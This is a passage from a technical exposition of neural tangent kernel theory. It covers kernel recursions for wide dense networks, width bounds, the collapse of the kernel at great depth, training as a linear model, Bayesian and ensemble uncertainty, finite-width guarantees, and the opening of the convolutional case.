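b_j⁽ˡ⁾ = φ′(z_j⁽ˡ⁾) (1/√n) Σ_i ω_ij b_i⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

The weights ω_ij are not independent of b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾, because the forward pass used them to compute layer l + 1, on which b⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ depends. If they were independent, averaging over them would multiply the inner product of the b vectors by K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾. Arora and colleagues observe that the forward pass on two inputs fixes the weights of each unit only along two directions, those of a(x) and a(x′). In all other directions the weights remain independent Gaussian draws. Replacing the whole weight matrix with a new random copy therefore changes the result only by order 1/√n, up to logarithms. Hayou and colleagues call this replacement gradient independence. They note that earlier work used it as an approximation for years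 before Greg Yang proved that it gives the exact tangent kernel for standard architectures.

Computing gradients in an actual network takes a forward and a backward pass. The limiting kernels need only a forward pass, because every backward factor is a function of the forward kernels, with K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ depending only on K⁽ˡ⁾. The recursion evaluates the sum as Horner's method evaluates a polynomial. It multiplies the running total by the new K̇, which updates the backward factors of all earlier layers at once, and then adds the new K. It needs to store only the current K and Θ for each pair of inputs, along with the diagonal of K. Computation time grows linearly with depth. Lee and colleagues found that computing K for all pairs usually took less time than solving the linear equations for the predictions.

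With three hidden layers, the four terms of the sum for p and q are 0.175, 0.319, 0.506 and 0.738, from the first dense layer to the last. For an input paired with itself, each term equals 1. A gradient step on p therefore changes the output at q much less through the first layer's weights than through the last layer's.

### How wide the layers must be

A network with more than one hidden layer can approach infinite width in several ways. Jacot and colleagues let the widths go to infinity one after another, starting with the first hidden layer. This keeps the proofs short because each layer's inputs have already reached their limit. But it describes networks in which each hidden layer is far wider than the next, whereas the hidden layers of real networks usually have similar widths. They remark that their results should also hold as long as the width of the narrowest hidden layer goes to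 infinity.

Other proofs let all the layers widen at once. Lee and colleagues report that Alexander Matthews and colleagues let the widths grow at different rates and derived how fast the network converges to a Gaussian process. Greg Yang's 2019 proof for the tangent kernel let all widths grow at the same rate. Arora and colleagues proved a bound that depends only on the narrowest hidden layer, so the widths can grow at any relative rates.

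At a fixed depth, all of these limits give the same kernels. For hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, the variance of K̂(x, x) in the ReLU example is

(1 + 5/n₁)(1 + 5/n₂) ⋯ (1 + 5/n_L) − 1,

and this tends to zero whenever every width grows, in any order. The outcome changes only if the number of factors grows along with the widths, a case that belongs to the theory of finite networks.

The theorem of Arora and colleagues concerns ReLU networks with L hidden layers and two inputs of length at most one. If every hidden layer has a width of at least a constant times

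(L⁶/ε⁴) · log(L/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the empirical tangent kernel of the random network differs from its limit by at most (L + 1)ε. For inputs of length one, Θ(x, x) is L + 1, so ε is the error relative to the kernel's own scale.

The fourth power of ε comes from the kink of the ReLU. When the angle between two inputs is small, Ṫ falls in proportion to the angle, while K falls only in proportion to its square. To guarantee an error of ε in Ṫ, the proof therefore needs an error of order ε² in K. Errors in K shrink like 1/√n, so this takes a width of order 1/ε⁴. Of the six factors of L, two come from the way errors in K accumulate over the layers. The other four arise because a backward factor multiplies up to L values of Ṫ, so each value must be more accurate by a factor of L, and the required width grows as the fourth power of that accuracy.

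For three hidden layers and ε = 0.1, the ratio L⁶/ε⁴ is 7.3 million, before including the constant and the logarithm. The bound guarantees convergence but gives little indication of the width a network needs in practice. In an experiment by Jacot and colleagues with three hidden ReLU layers, the empirical kernel was close to its limit at much smaller widths. They plotted the tangent kernel between one fixed point on the unit circle and all the other points, for ten random networks of width 500 and ten of width 10,000. The wider networks' curves were smoother and varied less, but the average curve was very similar at both widths.

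### Kernels of very deep networks

After the widths have gone to infinity, one can let the depth grow as well. For ReLU units, K then loses all trace of the angle between the inputs. Take two inputs of length one and let θ be the angle whose cosine is K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′). The formula for T gives the cosine of the angle in the next layer:

cos θ_new = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π ≈ cos θ + θ³/(3π) for small θ.

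Since cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, the new angle is about θ − θ²/(3π), so 1/θ grows by about 1/(3π) with each layer. After many layers θ ≈ 3π/l, whatever the angle between the original inputs. Hayou and colleagues prove the equivalent result that 1 − K⁽ˡ⁾ behaves like 9π²/(2l²).

The tangent kernel behaves differently. The slope factor is K̇ = 1 − θ/π ≈ 1 − 3/l, so the product of these factors from layer l up to layer L is approximately (l/L)³. The term of layer l in the sum over layers is therefore close to (l/L)³ for distinct inputs, and exactly 1 for an input paired with itself. The L + 1 terms add up to about L/4 for distinct inputs and L + 1 for an input paired with itself, so the ratio tends to 1/4 as L grows. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau state this limit for ReLU units in *The Curse of Depth in Kernel Regime*, and a limit of 1/3 for tanh, an S-shaped function for which K̇ behaves like 1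 − 2/l.

Iterating the recursions for p and q shows how slowly the limit approaches.

| Hidden layers | K(p, q) | Angle θ | Θ(p, q) | Θ(p, p) | Θ(p, q)/Θ(p, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 52.5° | 0.942 | 2 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 46.9° | 1.351 | 3 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.738 | 42.4° | 1.738 | 4 | 0.434 |
| 10 | 0.898 | 26.1° | 4.11 | 11 | 0.373 |
| 30 | 0.975 | 12.9° | 9.8 | 31 | 0.317 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 4.8° | 28.0 | 101 | 0.278 |
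| 300 | 0.9996 | 1.7° | 78.6 | 301 | 0.261 |

In the limit, neither kernel is useful for prediction. K equals 1 for every pair, so its matrix on two or more training inputs has no inverse. The normalized Θ is 1 on the diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. This matrix has an inverse, so regression fits m training targets exactly, but every new input has kernel value 1/4 with every training input. The prediction at any new input is therefore the sum of the targets divided by m + 3, which is close to their average when m is large.

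Hayou and colleagues describe the same collapse through the eigenvalues of the kernel on the sphere. The eigenvalue of the constant function tends to a positive limit, while the eigenvalue of every other spherical harmonic, the sphere's counterpart of a sine wave, tends to zero. For distinct inputs, they show that Θ/L approaches its limit at the rate log(L)/L, with upper and lower bounds of this order. The table is consistent with this rate. At 10, 100 and 300 hidden layers, the ratio exceeds 1/4 by 0.123, 0.028 and 0.011, each close to 0.6 · log(L + 1)/(L + 1).

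Most of this excess is the same for all pairs of inputs, and the part that depends on the angle shrinks faster, roughly like 1/L. Two inputs at a right angle have K = 0.318 after one hidden layer and K = 0.494 after two, which is about where p and q start (0.5). At 300 hidden layers, the normalized tangent kernel is 0.259 for the inputs at a right angle and 0.261 for p and q.

### The variances of weights and biases

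The slow rate of log(L)/L holds only for special choices of σ_w and σ_b. Whether it holds depends on the value of K̇(x, x) in the deep layers, which is the factor by which the squared length of the backward vector b changes per layer. If this factor is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where gradients vanish with depth and all inputs become perfectly correlated. If it is above 1, gradients grow exponentially. For tanh units this is the chaotic phase, in which the correlation between even very similar inputs falls to a fixed value below 1. The boundary between the phases is called the edge of chaos.

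Lee and colleagues explain the two phases for tanh by whether the biases or the weights dominate. Every input receives the same random biases, so when the biases dominate, all inputs end up close to the same vector. When the weights dominate, repeated random projection separates inputs that started out close together.

For ReLU units the edge of chaos is a single point, σ_w = 1 and σ_b = 0 in the convention with the factor √2, so all the worked examples lie on it. In the ordered phase, where σ_w is below 1, Hayou and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel between distinct inputs approaches a constant exponentially fast. For σ_w above 1, the variance K(x, x) grows exponentially with depth. One example from the ordered phase is σ_w² = σ_b² = 1/2. For inputs of length one, K(x, x) stays at 1, and since T(ρ) is never less than ρ, the gap 1 − K(x, x′) at least halves in every layer. After twenty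 hidden layers the angle between p and q is below 0.04 degrees, compared with 17 degrees on the edge of chaos. Θ tends to 2 for every pair, including an input with itself, so the tangent kernel matrix also becomes singular in the limit.

Biases are essential to this example. Without them, both kernels of a ReLU network are proportional to σ_w^(2(L + 1)), so changing σ_w only rescales them, which has no effect on noise-free regression.

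### Accuracy at different depths

Lee and colleagues used K for Gaussian process regression on images and found that the accuracy reflected the phases. Accuracy was high near the critical values of σ_w and σ_b and fell with distance from them, more steeply for deeper kernels. They point out that regression can use only the difference between K⁽ˡ⁾ and its limit, and that this difference eventually becomes too small for the computer's number format as the depth l grows.

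Even with tuned variances, greater depth did not consistently help. With ReLU units and 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the kernel that did best on the validation data had three hidden layers and classified 55.7% of the test images correctly, while the best trained dense network reached 53.1%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the best kernel had one hidden layer for 50,000 training images and twenty for 1,000.

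Hayou and colleagues compared kernel regression using the tangent kernel with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of examples. They used networks with 3, 30 and 300 layers. The table gives test accuracy in percent for dense ReLU networks on the edge of chaos.

| Layers | MNIST, kernel | MNIST, trained network | CIFAR-10, kernel | CIFAR-10, trained network |
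|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.64 | 97.05 | 48.13 | 55.13 |
| 30 | 96.95 | 97.55 | 48.32 | 56.10 |
| 300 | about 10 (chance) | 98.14 | about 10 (chance) | 30.25 |

In the ordered phase, both methods failed at 30 layers. On the edge of chaos, kernel regression worked at 30 layers and failed at 300, as the two rates suggest, but the rates do not predict the exact depth of failure. Normalized kernel values of 0.259 and 0.261 differ by far more than single-precision rounding error, so the failure at 300 layers may also depend on the amount of data and the numerical method. The small gaps on MNIST mean little, because the kernel regression there used only 10,000 images.

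The contrast between training a finite network and regression with the infinite-width kernel is much larger at 300 layers. The trained ReLU network had its best MNIST result at that depth, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 30%. The trained tanh network had its best results on both datasets, 98.54% on MNIST and 58.25% on CIFAR-10, while regression with its tangent kernel did no better than chance.

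## Training a wide dense network to convergence

The recursions for K and Θ describe a network whose weights are still random. A differential equation for the outputs connects these kernels to training. In the infinite-width limit, its coefficients are constant, so we can solve it exactly and predict the result of training without training the network.

### The equation for the outputs

Let x_1, …, x_m be the training inputs and y_1, …, y_m their targets, and let the loss be ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)². Gradient flow moves every weight θ_p against the gradient of this loss:

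dθ_p/dt = −Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p.

By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · dθ_p/dt = −Σ_i Θ̂_t(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i),

where Θ̂_t is the empirical tangent kernel at time t. On the training inputs themselves, with f and y as vectors of length m, this becomes

df/dt = −Θ̂_t (f − y).

The equation holds for every network with differentiable outputs, at any width. It implies that the loss changes at the rate −(f − y)ᵀΘ̂_t(f − y), which is never positive. If the smallest eigenvalue of Θ̂_t stays above a fixed positive number, the loss falls to zero, even though it is not convex in the weights.

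A learning rate η multiplies the right-hand side. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, averages the loss over the examples, which divides the right-hand side by m. Both factors only rescale time, so the formulas below use the summed loss and η = 1 unless noted otherwise.

At finite width the equation is hard to solve because Θ̂_t changes along with the weights. As the width grows, this change disappears.

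### Why the kernel stays constant

A very small case shows the mechanism. Take one hidden layer of n units without a nonlinearity, and a single training input p of length one. With u_j = w_j·p, the output at p is f = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j u_j and the empirical kernel is Θ̂ = (1/n) Σ_j (u_j² + v_j²), which tends to 2. Gradient flow gives

du_j/dt = −(f − y) v_j/√n,  dv_j/dt = −(f − y) u_j/√n.

Suppose the output starts at 0 and the target is 1. The error decays roughly like e^(−2t), and its integral over all time is 1/2, so v_j moves by about u_j/(2√n) in total and u_j by about v_j/(2√n). At width 10,000, a weight of typical size 1 changes by about 0.005. The change in v_j shifts the output by about u_j²/(2n), and the change in u_j shifts it by about v_j²/(2n). These shifts are tiny but all positive, so across all n units they add up to a change of about 1.

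The changes in the kernel mostly cancel instead. The term u_j² + v_j² changes at the rate −4(f − y)u_jv_j/√n, and the products u_jv_j are negative about as often as they are positive. Adding the rates over all units gives dΘ̂/dt = −4(f − y)f/n. Dividing by df/dt = −Θ̂(f − y) and integrating gives an exact relation:

Θ̂_t² = Θ̂_0² + 4(f_t² − f_0²)/n.

If the kernel starts at 2, training a network of width n raises it to about 2 + 1/n. At width 100 this is an increase of 0.01, while the random initial weights have already moved the kernel about 0.2 from its infinite-width limit.

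The theorem of Jacot and colleagues applies to networks of any depth, and the convergence to Θ is uniform over any fixed training period. They assume that the nonlinearity has bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU, although they expect the result to hold without this condition. They also assume that the integral of the error's size over the training period stays bounded as the width grows. Squared loss meets this condition because the error never increases. The theorem also covers training in which the errors that drive the weights come from another network, as when two networks train against each other.

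In the proof, the change in each hidden activation shrinks as the width grows, but the combined change does not, so the lower layers contribute to learning. However, no single hidden unit learns to represent anything new, which is Halverson's main complaint about this limit.

### The network as a linear model

A weight vector that barely moves suggests a Taylor expansion. In their 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues compared the network with its first-order approximation around the initial weights,

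f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + Σ_p ∂f_0(x)/∂θ_p · (θ_p − θ_p(0)),

which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Its gradients never change, so its tangent kernel is exactly constant.

Their theorem assumes hidden layers of equal width n, a nonlinearity whose slope has no jumps, and a limiting kernel matrix Θ(X, X) whose smallest eigenvalue is positive. With probability close to one, three quantities then stay below a constant times 1/√n throughout training: the gap between f and f_lin at any input of length at most one, the change in the empirical kernel, and the distance the weights travel, divided by √n. The weight vector as a whole therefore moves at most a constant distance, however many weights it contains.

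The proof must avoid circular reasoning, because the kernel stays close to its initial value if the weights move little, the weights move little if the error decays quickly, and the error decays quickly if the kernel stays close to its initial value. It does this by considering the first time the weights would leave a small ball around their starting point. Until then the kernel is nearly constant, so the error decays exponentially and its integral over time is finite. This bounds how far the weights move, and for large n the bound is smaller than the ball's radius, so the weights never leave the ball.

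*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) explains how the rate 1/√n for one hidden layer follows from the remainder of the Taylor expansion. The gap between f and f_lin is at most half the largest second derivative times the squared distance the weights move. Each hidden unit has its own weights, so the matrix of second derivatives is block-diagonal, with one block per unit, and each block carries the factor 1/√n from the output layer. The distance is of order one, so this bound is of order 1/√n.

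Zhu also shows that the second derivative can be as large as √n if one measures the movement by the unit that moves furthest instead of by Euclidean length. Zhu concludes that this route cannot give the rate 1/√n, but the conclusion relies on bounding the movement only by order one. Each unit moves by order 1/√n, so the second-order term is at most of order √n · (1/√n)² = 1/√n.

The kernel may change even less than the theorem guarantees. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the width n grew, the relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell like 1/√n, and the relative change in the matrices between hidden layers fell like 1/n. The change in both empirical kernels fell at a rate closer to 1/n than to 1/√n, as in the small example.

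### The solution for squared loss

With a constant kernel, the equation on the training inputs has the solution

f_t(X) − y = e^(−tΘ(X, X)) (f_0(X) − y).

The matrix exponential multiplies each eigenvector of Θ(X, X) by e^(−λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. The error therefore splits into m components that evolve independently, each decaying at its own rate λ. A component with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. This happens to the alternating targets on the hexagon, which a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases cannot fit.

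Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel on 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, approximating the kernel with a network of width 10,000. With the loss averaged over the examples, the eigenvalues are 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At a learning rate of 1, the error halves every 15 steps along the first eigenvector, every 640 along the second and every 890 along the third. The first eigenvector is almost a constant function, so the network learns the average target long before anything else. Directions with small eigenvalues often contain more noise than signal, so the large gaps between eigenvalues are a reason to stop training early.

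They also tested the speeds. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial function by half of the second component, so in the limit the function should move to the target in a straight line. They trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones stayed closer to this line. Narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts, probably because their kernels grow during training. On inputs around the unit circle, the kernel of a network of width 500 had visibly grown after 200 steps, while at width 10,000 it had hardly changed.

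At a new input x, integrating the equation gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + A_t(x)(y − f_0(X)),  A_t(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(I − e^(−tΘ(X, X))).

The row vector A_t(x) contains the weight that the prediction at x gives to each training input, and it is not random. The initial outputs are Gaussian with covariance K, and f_t is an affine function of them, so the outputs remain a Gaussian process at every time t. Their mean and covariance over random initializations are

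μ_t(x) = A_t(x) y,

Σ_t(x, x′) = K(x, x′) − A_t(x)K(X, x′) − K(x, X)A_t(x′)ᵀ + A_t(x)K(X, X)A_t(x′)ᵀ.

K enters only through the covariance of the untrained networks' outputs, and Θ enters only through A_t, which describes how training changes those outputs. As t grows, the exponential vanishes and A_t(x) tends to A(x) = Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹. The mean is then the kernel regression prediction with Θ. At the training inputs the covariance is zero, because every network fits every target exactly. Elsewhere, a trained network's output still includes f_0(x) − A(x)f_0(X), the part of its random initial function that training does not remove.

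### Bayesian prediction and training by gradient descent

Bayesian inference starts from the same random functions but conditions them on f(X) = y, which is noise-free Gaussian process regression with kernel K.

Gradient descent reaches exactly this distribution if it trains only the last layer. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so the linear model is exact, and the kernel that drives the motion is K. With K in place of Θ, the general covariance simplifies. At time t the variance is

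K(x, x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹(I − e^(−2tK(X, X)))K(X, x),

which goes from the prior variance at t = 0 to the posterior variance as t grows. To draw a sample from the posterior, one can therefore draw a random wide network and train its last layer until it fits the data. Lee and colleagues trace this method, called sample-then-optimize, to earlier work by Alexander Matthews and colleagues on linear models.

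If all layers train, the covariance terms no longer combine, because K is the covariance of the outputs at initialization and Θ determines how the outputs change during training. The mean output is still the posterior mean for a prior with kernel Θ, but the covariance is not the posterior covariance for that prior. Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They mention an exception for networks without nonlinearities or biases, where Θ is a multiple of K.

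When all layers are trained, the predictions of converged networks vary at every input at least as much as samples from the Bayesian posterior under K. The random part of a converged network's prediction is f_0(x) − A f_0(X) for some row vector A, and its variance is smallest when A = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹, which is the value of A for the posterior.

### Two training inputs

If we train the network with one hidden layer of ReLU units on the points p and q, which are 60 degrees apart, the kernel matrix Θ(X, X) has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are therefore (1, 1), with eigenvalue 2.942, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.058.

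With labels (1, 1), the average error over random networks decays at the rate 2.942 and falls to 1% of its initial value by t = 1.57. With labels (1, −1), the rate is only 1.058 and the error doesn't reach 1% until t = 4.35. The network fits equal labels at p and q almost three times as fast as opposite labels because a step that raises the output at one point also raises it at the other. Training only the last layer lowers the rates to 1.609 and 0.391, and the error with labels (1, −1) then takes until t = 11.8 to fall to 1%.

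The input midway between the two training points, 30 degrees from each, has Θ = 1.603 and K = 0.881 with both. For labels (1, 1), the trained network's mean prediction at this input is 2 · 1.603/2.942 = 1.089, and the Bayesian mean is 2 · 0.881/1.609 = 1.095. Linear regression through the same two points would give 1.155. For labels (1, −1), all three predictions are zero by symmetry.

The methods differ more away from the data. The point q − p also has length one and lies 60 degrees from q and 120 degrees from p.

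| Test input | Quantity | All layers trained | Last layer only (Bayesian under K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | Mean, labels (1, 1) | 1.089 | 1.095 |
| Midway | Mean, labels (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Midway | Variance | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| q − p | Mean, labels (1, 1) | 0.301 | 0.446 |
| q − p | Mean, labels (1, −1) | −0.945 | −1.279 |
| q − p | Variance | 0.559 | 0.520 |

The variances do not depend on the labels. Before training, the variance at both test inputs is 1.

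### Uncertainty from one network

Many practitioners use the variance of trained networks to measure uncertainty by training a deep ensemble, several networks with different random starts, and checking how much they disagree at an input. This multiplies the training compute by the size of the ensemble. Random network distillation, introduced for novelty detection, needs less compute. It fixes one random network g as a target, trains a second network u to imitate g on the training inputs, and treats a large squared error (u − g)² at a new input as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

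Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, in the infinite-width limit, random network distillation and deep ensembles give the same uncertainty measure up to a factor of two. The distillation error u − g obeys the training equation with all targets equal to zero. It starts as the difference of two independent random networks, so its initial covariance is 2K instead of K. Doubling the initial covariance doubles the final covariance, so the expected squared error is twice the ensemble variance. At q − p in the example, the expected squared error is 1.118.

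One network with many outputs can replace the ensemble, because in the infinite-width limit its outputs remain independent throughout training, even though they share hidden layers. Half the squared error, averaged over H outputs, therefore has the same distribution as the sample variance of H + 1 separately trained networks.

The spread is still not a Bayesian posterior, since K and Θ differ, but a different target changes this. The last layer's contribution to Θ is K, so the earlier layers contribute Θ − K. Zanger and colleagues build a target with exactly this covariance by multiplying the gradient of u at initialization by a vector of random numbers, with zeros in the places of the last layer's weights. The initial error then has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ, and the final error has variance

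Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x).

This is the posterior variance for a prior with kernel Θ. Adding one such error to the mean prediction gives an exact sample from that posterior. Bobby He and colleagues had used the same correction for ensembles in 2020.

Zanger and colleagues call this the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, but its prior is a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, whereas the functions that untrained networks compute have kernel K. In the example, the posterior variance under Θ is 0.254 midway and 1.394 at q − p. These values are several times those in the table, partly because the prior variance is 2 instead of 1.

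The experiment compared an ensemble of 512 independently trained networks with a single distillation model with 512 outputs, on a synthetic three-dimensional problem with 10 training points and 5,000 test points. The difference between the two uncertainty estimates fell sharply as the networks became wider. It is still unknown how closely the methods agree in networks that learn features.

### Comparisons with trained networks

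Several experiments test the closed-form predictions against ordinary training. Novak and colleagues used gradient descent to train 100 networks of width 2048 with erf units on noisy values of sin(x), with inputs drawn between −π and π. The exact infinite-width calculation closely matched the mean and spread of the ensemble's predictions, as well as the training and test losses over time. This is an easy test because the task is smooth and one-dimensional.

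Lee and colleagues did a similar test with 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8192, trained on 128 examples. They tracked the outputs for inputs on the line between two training inputs from different classes. The mean and variance across the ensemble matched the formulas for μ_t and Σ_t throughout training. The Bayesian posterior under K was similar to the ensemble's distribution at the end of training, but noticeably different.

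The theory also predicts how an individual network trains, not just the average, if one uses that network's own empirical kernel at initialization. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2048, trained on 256 small photographs of horses and planes, the linear model reproduced the paths of single outputs and, approximately, of single weights. The limiting kernel Θ gave less accurate predictions. The small linear example shows the reason, since its empirical kernel differs from Θ by order 1/√n at initialization and then changes by only about 1/n during training.

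Lee and colleagues also found that a residual network with 1,024 channels matched its linear model when trained on all of CIFAR-10. At a fixed width, however, the gap between a dense network and its linear model grew as they increased the number of training examples from 32 to 4,096. With more data, the network must therefore be wider to keep the approximation equally accurate.

Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 50 and 1,000 on four points of the unit circle, with ten random initializations at each width, and compared their outputs with the limiting Gaussian distribution. The mean and variance looked close to the limit even at width 50.

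### Guarantees at finite width

Theorems about the limit do not specify how wide a network has to be. Arora and colleagues gave the first bound for a finite ReLU network that trains for an unlimited time. They multiply the output by a small number κ, so that the network starts close to zero and the term from the initial outputs is negligible. Let λ_0 be the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X), and let all L hidden layers have the same width. For any test input of length one, the trained network's prediction is within ε of kernel regression with Θ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if two conditions hold:

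- 1/κ equals a suitable polynomial in 1/ε and log(m/δ);
- the width is at least a polynomial in 1/κ, L, 1/λ_0, m and log(1/δ).

The small multiplier κ shrinks the kernel by a factor of κ², which slows training but leaves the regression unchanged. The weights must also move 1/κ times as far to produce the same output, so the network must be wider to keep the kernel constant. Because the failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm, the guarantee extends to exponentially many test inputs at once. A trained network that satisfies the conditions therefore generalizes as well as its kernel does.

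Arora and colleagues do not state the degree of the polynomial. Zhu gives explicit constants for a simpler case, with a proof fully checked in the proof assistant Lean. Zhu produced the Lean code with AI assistance under human supervision.

Zhu's theorem concerns one hidden layer of units with a smooth, bounded nonlinearity such as tanh, and biases that stay fixed. The hidden units come in identical pairs with output weights 1 and −1, so the initial output is exactly zero. If λ_0 is positive and the width is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies

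‖f_t(X) − y‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ_0 t/2).

In the infinite-width limit the exponent would be −2λ_0t, so the guaranteed rate is a quarter of the infinite-width rate. The proof allows for a loss of half of λ_0 from random error in the initial kernel, and half of the remainder from the kernel's change during training.

The width has to satisfy two requirements. The initial kernel must be close to its limit, which takes about 2 · 10⁸ units for 16 training inputs in 8 dimensions and δ = 0.01. The kernel must also stay close to its initial value, and this requirement is far more demanding. For tanh units, inputs of length one and labels of ±1, Zhu's constants combine to

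n > (672 m²/λ_0²)².

Numerical estimates of λ_0 for random inputs lie between 0.05 and 0.09. The required width is then 2.5 · 10¹⁵ to 5.4 · 10¹⁵ units for 16 inputs, and 1.0 · 10¹⁶ to 5.5 · 10¹⁶ for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions.

A network this wide is impossible to train in practice, and the experiments show that such width is unnecessary. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the changes in all hidden units push the kernel in the same direction, but in practice most of these changes cancel. Zhu also found that, in test cases, a sharper, classical estimate of the variance would reduce the width needed to guarantee the first requirement by a factor of 36 to 121, though the second requirement would still determine the total width.

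The formal proof is valuable because Lean required Zhu to prove steps that informal proofs take for granted, such as the existence of the gradient flow. The Lean proof still assumes λ_0 > 0, which earlier theorems guarantee for Gaussian weights without biases if no two training inputs are parallel.

### Finite steps and other losses

Actual training takes steps of finite size. With learning rate η, each step multiplies the error by I − ηΘ(X, X), so after i steps (I − ηΘ(X, X))^i replaces the exponential in all the formulas. The linear model converges if η < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X). The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires the stricter condition η < 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

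For p and q these limits are 0.68 and 0.5. At η = 0.5, one step multiplies the error along (1, 1) by −0.47 and the error along (1, −1) by 0.47. A larger step would shrink the error along (1, −1) faster but the error along (1, 1) more slowly, so 2/(λ_min + λ_max) is also the step size with the fastest guaranteed convergence.

Momentum, which adds a multiple β of the previous step to each new one, keeps the linear model solvable. The outputs then follow

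f_(i+1) = f_i − ηΘ(f_i − y) + β(f_i − f_(i−1)),

and the solution again splits along the eigenvectors of Θ.

For a general loss ℓ, the derivative of ℓ replaces the error in the training equation:

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) ∂ℓ/∂f(x_i).

The kernel is the same for every loss, but for losses other than squared error, the training equation is usually nonlinear in the outputs f. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which compares the targets with probabilities that a softmax function computes from the outputs. With this loss, the equation has no closed-form solution, and Lee and colleagues solved it numerically. The trained outputs are not exactly Gaussian, because they are not an affine function of the initial outputs.

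Cross-entropy also weakens the argument for a constant kernel. Under squared loss the error decays exponentially, so its integral over all time is finite and the weights stop moving. Under cross-entropy the loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. With a single training example and two classes, the output grows like log t and the error falls like 1/t, so the integral of the error diverges. Over any fixed training period the kernel still becomes constant as the width grows, but no fixed width guarantees that it stays nearly constant for all time.

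Lee and colleagues trained tanh networks on a two-class image task. The outputs of narrow networks moved away from those of the linear model early in training, and the gap became large at late times. The deviation began later in wider networks. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of width 2048 still behaved much like its linear model when both were trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, using cross-entropy, momentum and random batches of 64 examples.

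## A small convolutional network with a flattened output

The kernels of a dense network depend on two images x and x′ only through the inner products x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these numbers unchanged, so a wide dense network predicts equally well on photographs shuffled this way. The arrangement of the pixels matters in a convolutional layer, because each output value comes from a small window of neighbouring pixels. The layer applies the same weights, called a filter, at every position.

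The layer's width n is its number of channels. Each channel has its own filters and produces a whole image. In the infinite-width limit, n grows while the number of pixels d stays fixed.

### Why the kernel needs pairs of pixels

Take one-dimensional images, which are rows of d pixels, and close each row into a ring so that the last pixel is next to the first. Let a_js(x) be the value of channel j at pixel s. A convolutional layer with filter size q computes

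z_is(x) = (σ_w/√(nq)) Σ_j Σ_r ω_ijr a_(j, s+r)(x) + σ_b β_i,

where the offset r runs from −(q − 1)/2 to (q − 1)/2. The factor 1/√q keeps the variance from growing with the filter size.

Two channels have different filters, so in the limit they are independent, like two units of a dense layer. Pixels in the same channel share a filter, so z_is(x) and z_is′(x′) are correlated if the window around pixel s of x resembles the window around pixel s′ of x′. Golikov and colleagues point out that this dependence between pixels remains however many channels there are.

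The kernels must therefore keep track of it. For each pair of images, K and Θ become d × d tables:

K_ss′(x, x′) = E[z_is(x) z_is′(x′)],

and Θ_ss′(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of z_is(x) and z_is′(x′). For an input with a single channel, the table starts as K_ss′(x, x′) = x_s x′_s′. With several input channels, it starts as the average of these products over the channels.

### The convolution rule

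Fix the activations that enter the layer. Filter weights with different j or r are independent, so the covariance of z_is(x) and z_is′(x′) is

σ_b² + (σ_w²/q) Σ_r (1/n) Σ_j a_(j, s+r)(x) a_(j, s′+r)(x′).

The average over channels tends to the entry K_(s+r, s′+r)(x, x′) of the incoming kernel. The sum over r then averages q such entries, and this operation is A:

A(K)_ss′(x, x′) = (1/q) Σ_r K_(s+r, s′+r)(x, x′).

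For a filter of size 3, A averages the entries for the pixel pairs (s − 1, s′ − 1), (s, s′) and (s + 1, s′ + 1). Both pixels shift together, so A averages along a diagonal of the table and never mixes entries with different offsets s′ − s. Novak and colleagues' library computes A as an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, which graphics processors do quickly.

The new Θ again has one part from the layer's own weights and one from earlier weights. The derivative of z_is(x) with respect to ω_ijr is (σ_w/√(nq)) a_(j, s+r)(x). Multiplying by the corresponding derivative at pixel s′ of x′ and adding over j and r gives σ_w²A(K), and the bias adds σ_b². An earlier weight affects z_is(x) through every channel and every pixel in the window, so multiplying the derivatives for x and x′ gives terms containing ω_ijr ω_ikr′. These terms average to zero unless j = k and r = r′, and the rest add up to σ_w²A(Θ).

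| Operation | New K | New Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | σ_w²A(K) + σ_b² | σ_w²A(K) + σ_b² + σ_w²A(Θ) |

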